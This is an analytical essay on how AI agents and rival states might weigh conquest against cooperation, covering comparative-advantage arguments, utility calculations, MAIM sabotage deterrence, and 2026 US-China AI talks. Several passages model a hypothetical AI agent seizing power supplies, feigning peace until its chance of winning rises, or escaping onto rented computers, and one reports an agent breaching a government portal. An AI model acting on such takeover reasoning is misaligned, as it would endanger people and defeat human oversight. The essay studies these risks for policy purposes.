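Salib and Goldstein think people could remain useful for longer than many expect because of comparative advantage. Suppose a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour. She would give up $500 of legal work, so she is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant is slower. Similarly, an AI that searches for prime numbers might be short of chips and hire people to maintain its servers, so that it could use all its computing power for the search. This wouldn't work if the AI were short of energy, since people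 need energy too. Salib and Goldstein say such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply.

Comparative advantage explains why an agent might prefer trading with people to ignoring them, but the agent could still prefer conquest. Suppose people's work is worth 1 unit of resources a year to the agent, and the land and power they use would be worth 5. Conquest would then gain the agent 4 units a year, so if it used up 20 units, the agent would recover them in five years. Defenses could make conquest use up far more, but if p, the agent's chance of winning, is close to 1, people can keep the peace only by making coexistence worth nearly as much to the agent as total victory.

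Property rights can also increase p, because a rich agent can buy chips, robots and human allies. Suppose these rights raise c from 0.05 to 0.2, but over ten years the agent's wealth raises its chance of winning from 3 to 30 percent. The agent would stay peaceful at first and attack later. A government could tax or limit its wealth before then, but the agent might see that as the broken promise it had feared.

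The model treats all people as one player and all AIs as another. In a prepared world, an unaligned agent would face people defended by their own AI services, so its chance of winning could be much lower than in the model. But one agent's decision to keep a bargain wouldn't bind any other agent.

### Why abundance might make states more cautious

States have to build their defenses while competing with one another, and each might hope that AI will let it dominate the rest. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that AI could make gambling on dominance less attractive by making everyone much richer. If the world's resources could grow a thousandfold, securing that growth would matter more to a state than raising its share from 50 to 90 percent.

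Suppose two rivals each have 0.5 units now. If they cooperate, each ends up with 500. If one tries to dominate the other, it gets 900 if it wins and keeps its 0.5 if it loses. Drexler assumes logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of resources is worth the same amount, so going from 500 to 900 is worth much less than going from 0.5 to 500. Such a state gambles only if

p > ln(500 / 0.5) / ln(900 / 0.5) ≈ 92%

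A state with linear utility, which values every unit equally, gambles if

p > (500 − 0.5) / (900 − 0.5) ≈ 56%

The argument therefore depends heavily on risk aversion. A leader who cares only about having a larger share than a rival would behave much like the state with linear utility, no matter how large the total became.

The result also depends on what the loser keeps. If the loser received 100 units, a tenth of the enlarged total, the state with logarithmic utility would need only about 73 percent confidence of winning to prefer the gamble. It would need the same confidence without any growth if peace gave it 0.5, victory 0.9 and defeat 0.1. So growth makes a risk-averse state more cautious only if losing would mean missing most of that growth.

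Cooperation is also less attractive if the other side might cheat. If there is a 20 percent chance that the rival breaks the agreement and leaves the state with 0.5 units, the confidence that the state needs to gamble falls from 92 to about 74 percent. If the chance of betrayal is 50 percent, it falls to about 46 percent. Drexler acknowledges that abundance gives states a motive to cooperate but doesn't make them secure. For security, they would need working defenses and ways to verify that the other side isn't preparing to strike.

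He also argues that no state can justifiably be confident of winning an AI race, because it can't be sure what its rivals have developed in secret, how fast algorithms will improve, or how a conflict between AI systems would go. This is a strong argument against a gamble that requires 92 percent confidence. It is much weaker against one that requires 56 percent, because a leader then only has to believe that his side is somewhat more likely to win than lose. In 1914, armies on both sides believed in an advantage that didn't exist.

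Abundance gives people even less influence over an AI that isn't risk-averse. Suppose an agent with 0.01 units could have 10 at peace, or could gamble on winning all 1,000 and keep its 0.01 if it lost. It would need about a 60 percent chance of winning to prefer the gamble if its utility were logarithmic, but only about 1 percent if its utility were linear. Developers could try to train agents to avoid large gambles. This might be easier than giving an agent human values, but people would still need a way to tell whether the training had worked.

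### Coercive cooperation and sabotage

States may need pressure to recognize that they would gain from cooperating. Drexler proposes "coercive cooperation", which relies on the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between warning a rival of what will happen anyway and threatening it with punishment. For example, the United States could warn China that if neither country allows inspections, both will deploy automated weapons too quickly to know whether they are safe. It would be making a threat if it said it would bomb a Chinese data center unless China accepted inspections.

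Under this plan, each side uses the leverage it gains from military competition to persuade the other side's officials that cooperation is in their own interest. But a warning from a country that is building up its forces may sound like a threat, and hawkish officials have good reason to describe it as one.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely openly on threats. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals have a reason to act because they are in danger whether the state succeeds or loses control of its AI. They might begin with covert operations that spoil a training run, and could go as far as physical attacks on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this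 situation, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

Suppose a state thinks it has a 97 percent chance of dominating its rivals if nobody interferes, and that successful sabotage would leave it as badly off as losing. If its rivals have a 10 percent chance of sabotaging it successfully, its chance of dominating them falls to about 87 percent. This would deter the state with logarithmic utility in the earlier example, but not the one with linear utility. A 50 percent chance of successful sabotage would reduce its chance of dominating to about 49 percent and deter both.

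The rivals first have to recognize a bid for dominance. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is such a bid, and that spies flag 90 percent of these bids but also 10 percent of the harmless projects. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be real bids, so rivals that sabotaged every flagged project would mostly hit harmless ones. If they waited for better evidence, they might act too late.

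It is also hard to say what should count as crossing the line. AI systems will probably take over AI research gradually, and a rival that tolerated AI doing 50 percent of the work would have trouble justifying an attack at 55 percent. A precise limit on the number of chips would be easier to check, but better algorithms would soon make the limit too generous. If the rival needed four months to detect a violation and decide what to do, an AI whose ability doubled every two weeks would be 256 times as capable by then.

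Sabotage could also start the war MAIM is supposed to prevent. A government whose data center has just exploded may think a larger attack is coming, and some of the governments involved have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. They count setting thresholds for escalation and watching rival projects among the "wicked problems", open-ended problems in which each attempted solution can create new difficulties.

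MAIM also conflicts with parts of Drexler's plan, because MAIM works only if data centers remain vulnerable to sabotage. Protection that keeps an unaligned agent out of a data center would also hinder another country's hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues include missile defense that removes an enemy's ability to strike back among possible "superweapons", so a country that built Drexler's interceptors only for itself might provoke the sabotage it wanted to avoid. To avoid this, rivals would have to share the defenses or be able to check that the defenses couldn't support an attack.

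Even if MAIM worked, it would mostly restrain governments. States couldn't stop an agent that had already escaped onto thousands of rented computers by attacking a single data center. Deterrence might still delay the creation of such an agent, and leaders who feared that rivals would sabotage their projects would have a reason to accept inspections.

### What the United States and China have agreed

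When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the U.S. and China agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" in that title is Donald Trump's name for AI in general. The Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

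The channel could keep governments from mistaking an accident for an attack. Without it, if an American company's agent escaped and shut down a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing might assume that the US government had ordered the attack. Agents have already crossed borders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals.

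Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to share, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He thought the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Without that protection, a government might not want to admit that one of its companies had lost control of an agent, since the report could reveal what the agent could do.

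Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides would advance the new dialogue there. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the goals included sharing good practices for testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

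The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This is broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the new agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work. An officer who approves whatever a machine recommends would satisfy the agreement as Bessent described it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned that commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under the pressure of war.

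The competition has continued alongside the talks. On November 16, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent thinks the agreement won't affect the race for AI supremacy.

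The agreements could reduce the risk of accidental war, but they don't let either country check whether the other is trying to dominate it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Leaders in both countries may therefore think they can win, and Drexler's argument works only if they doubt that they can.
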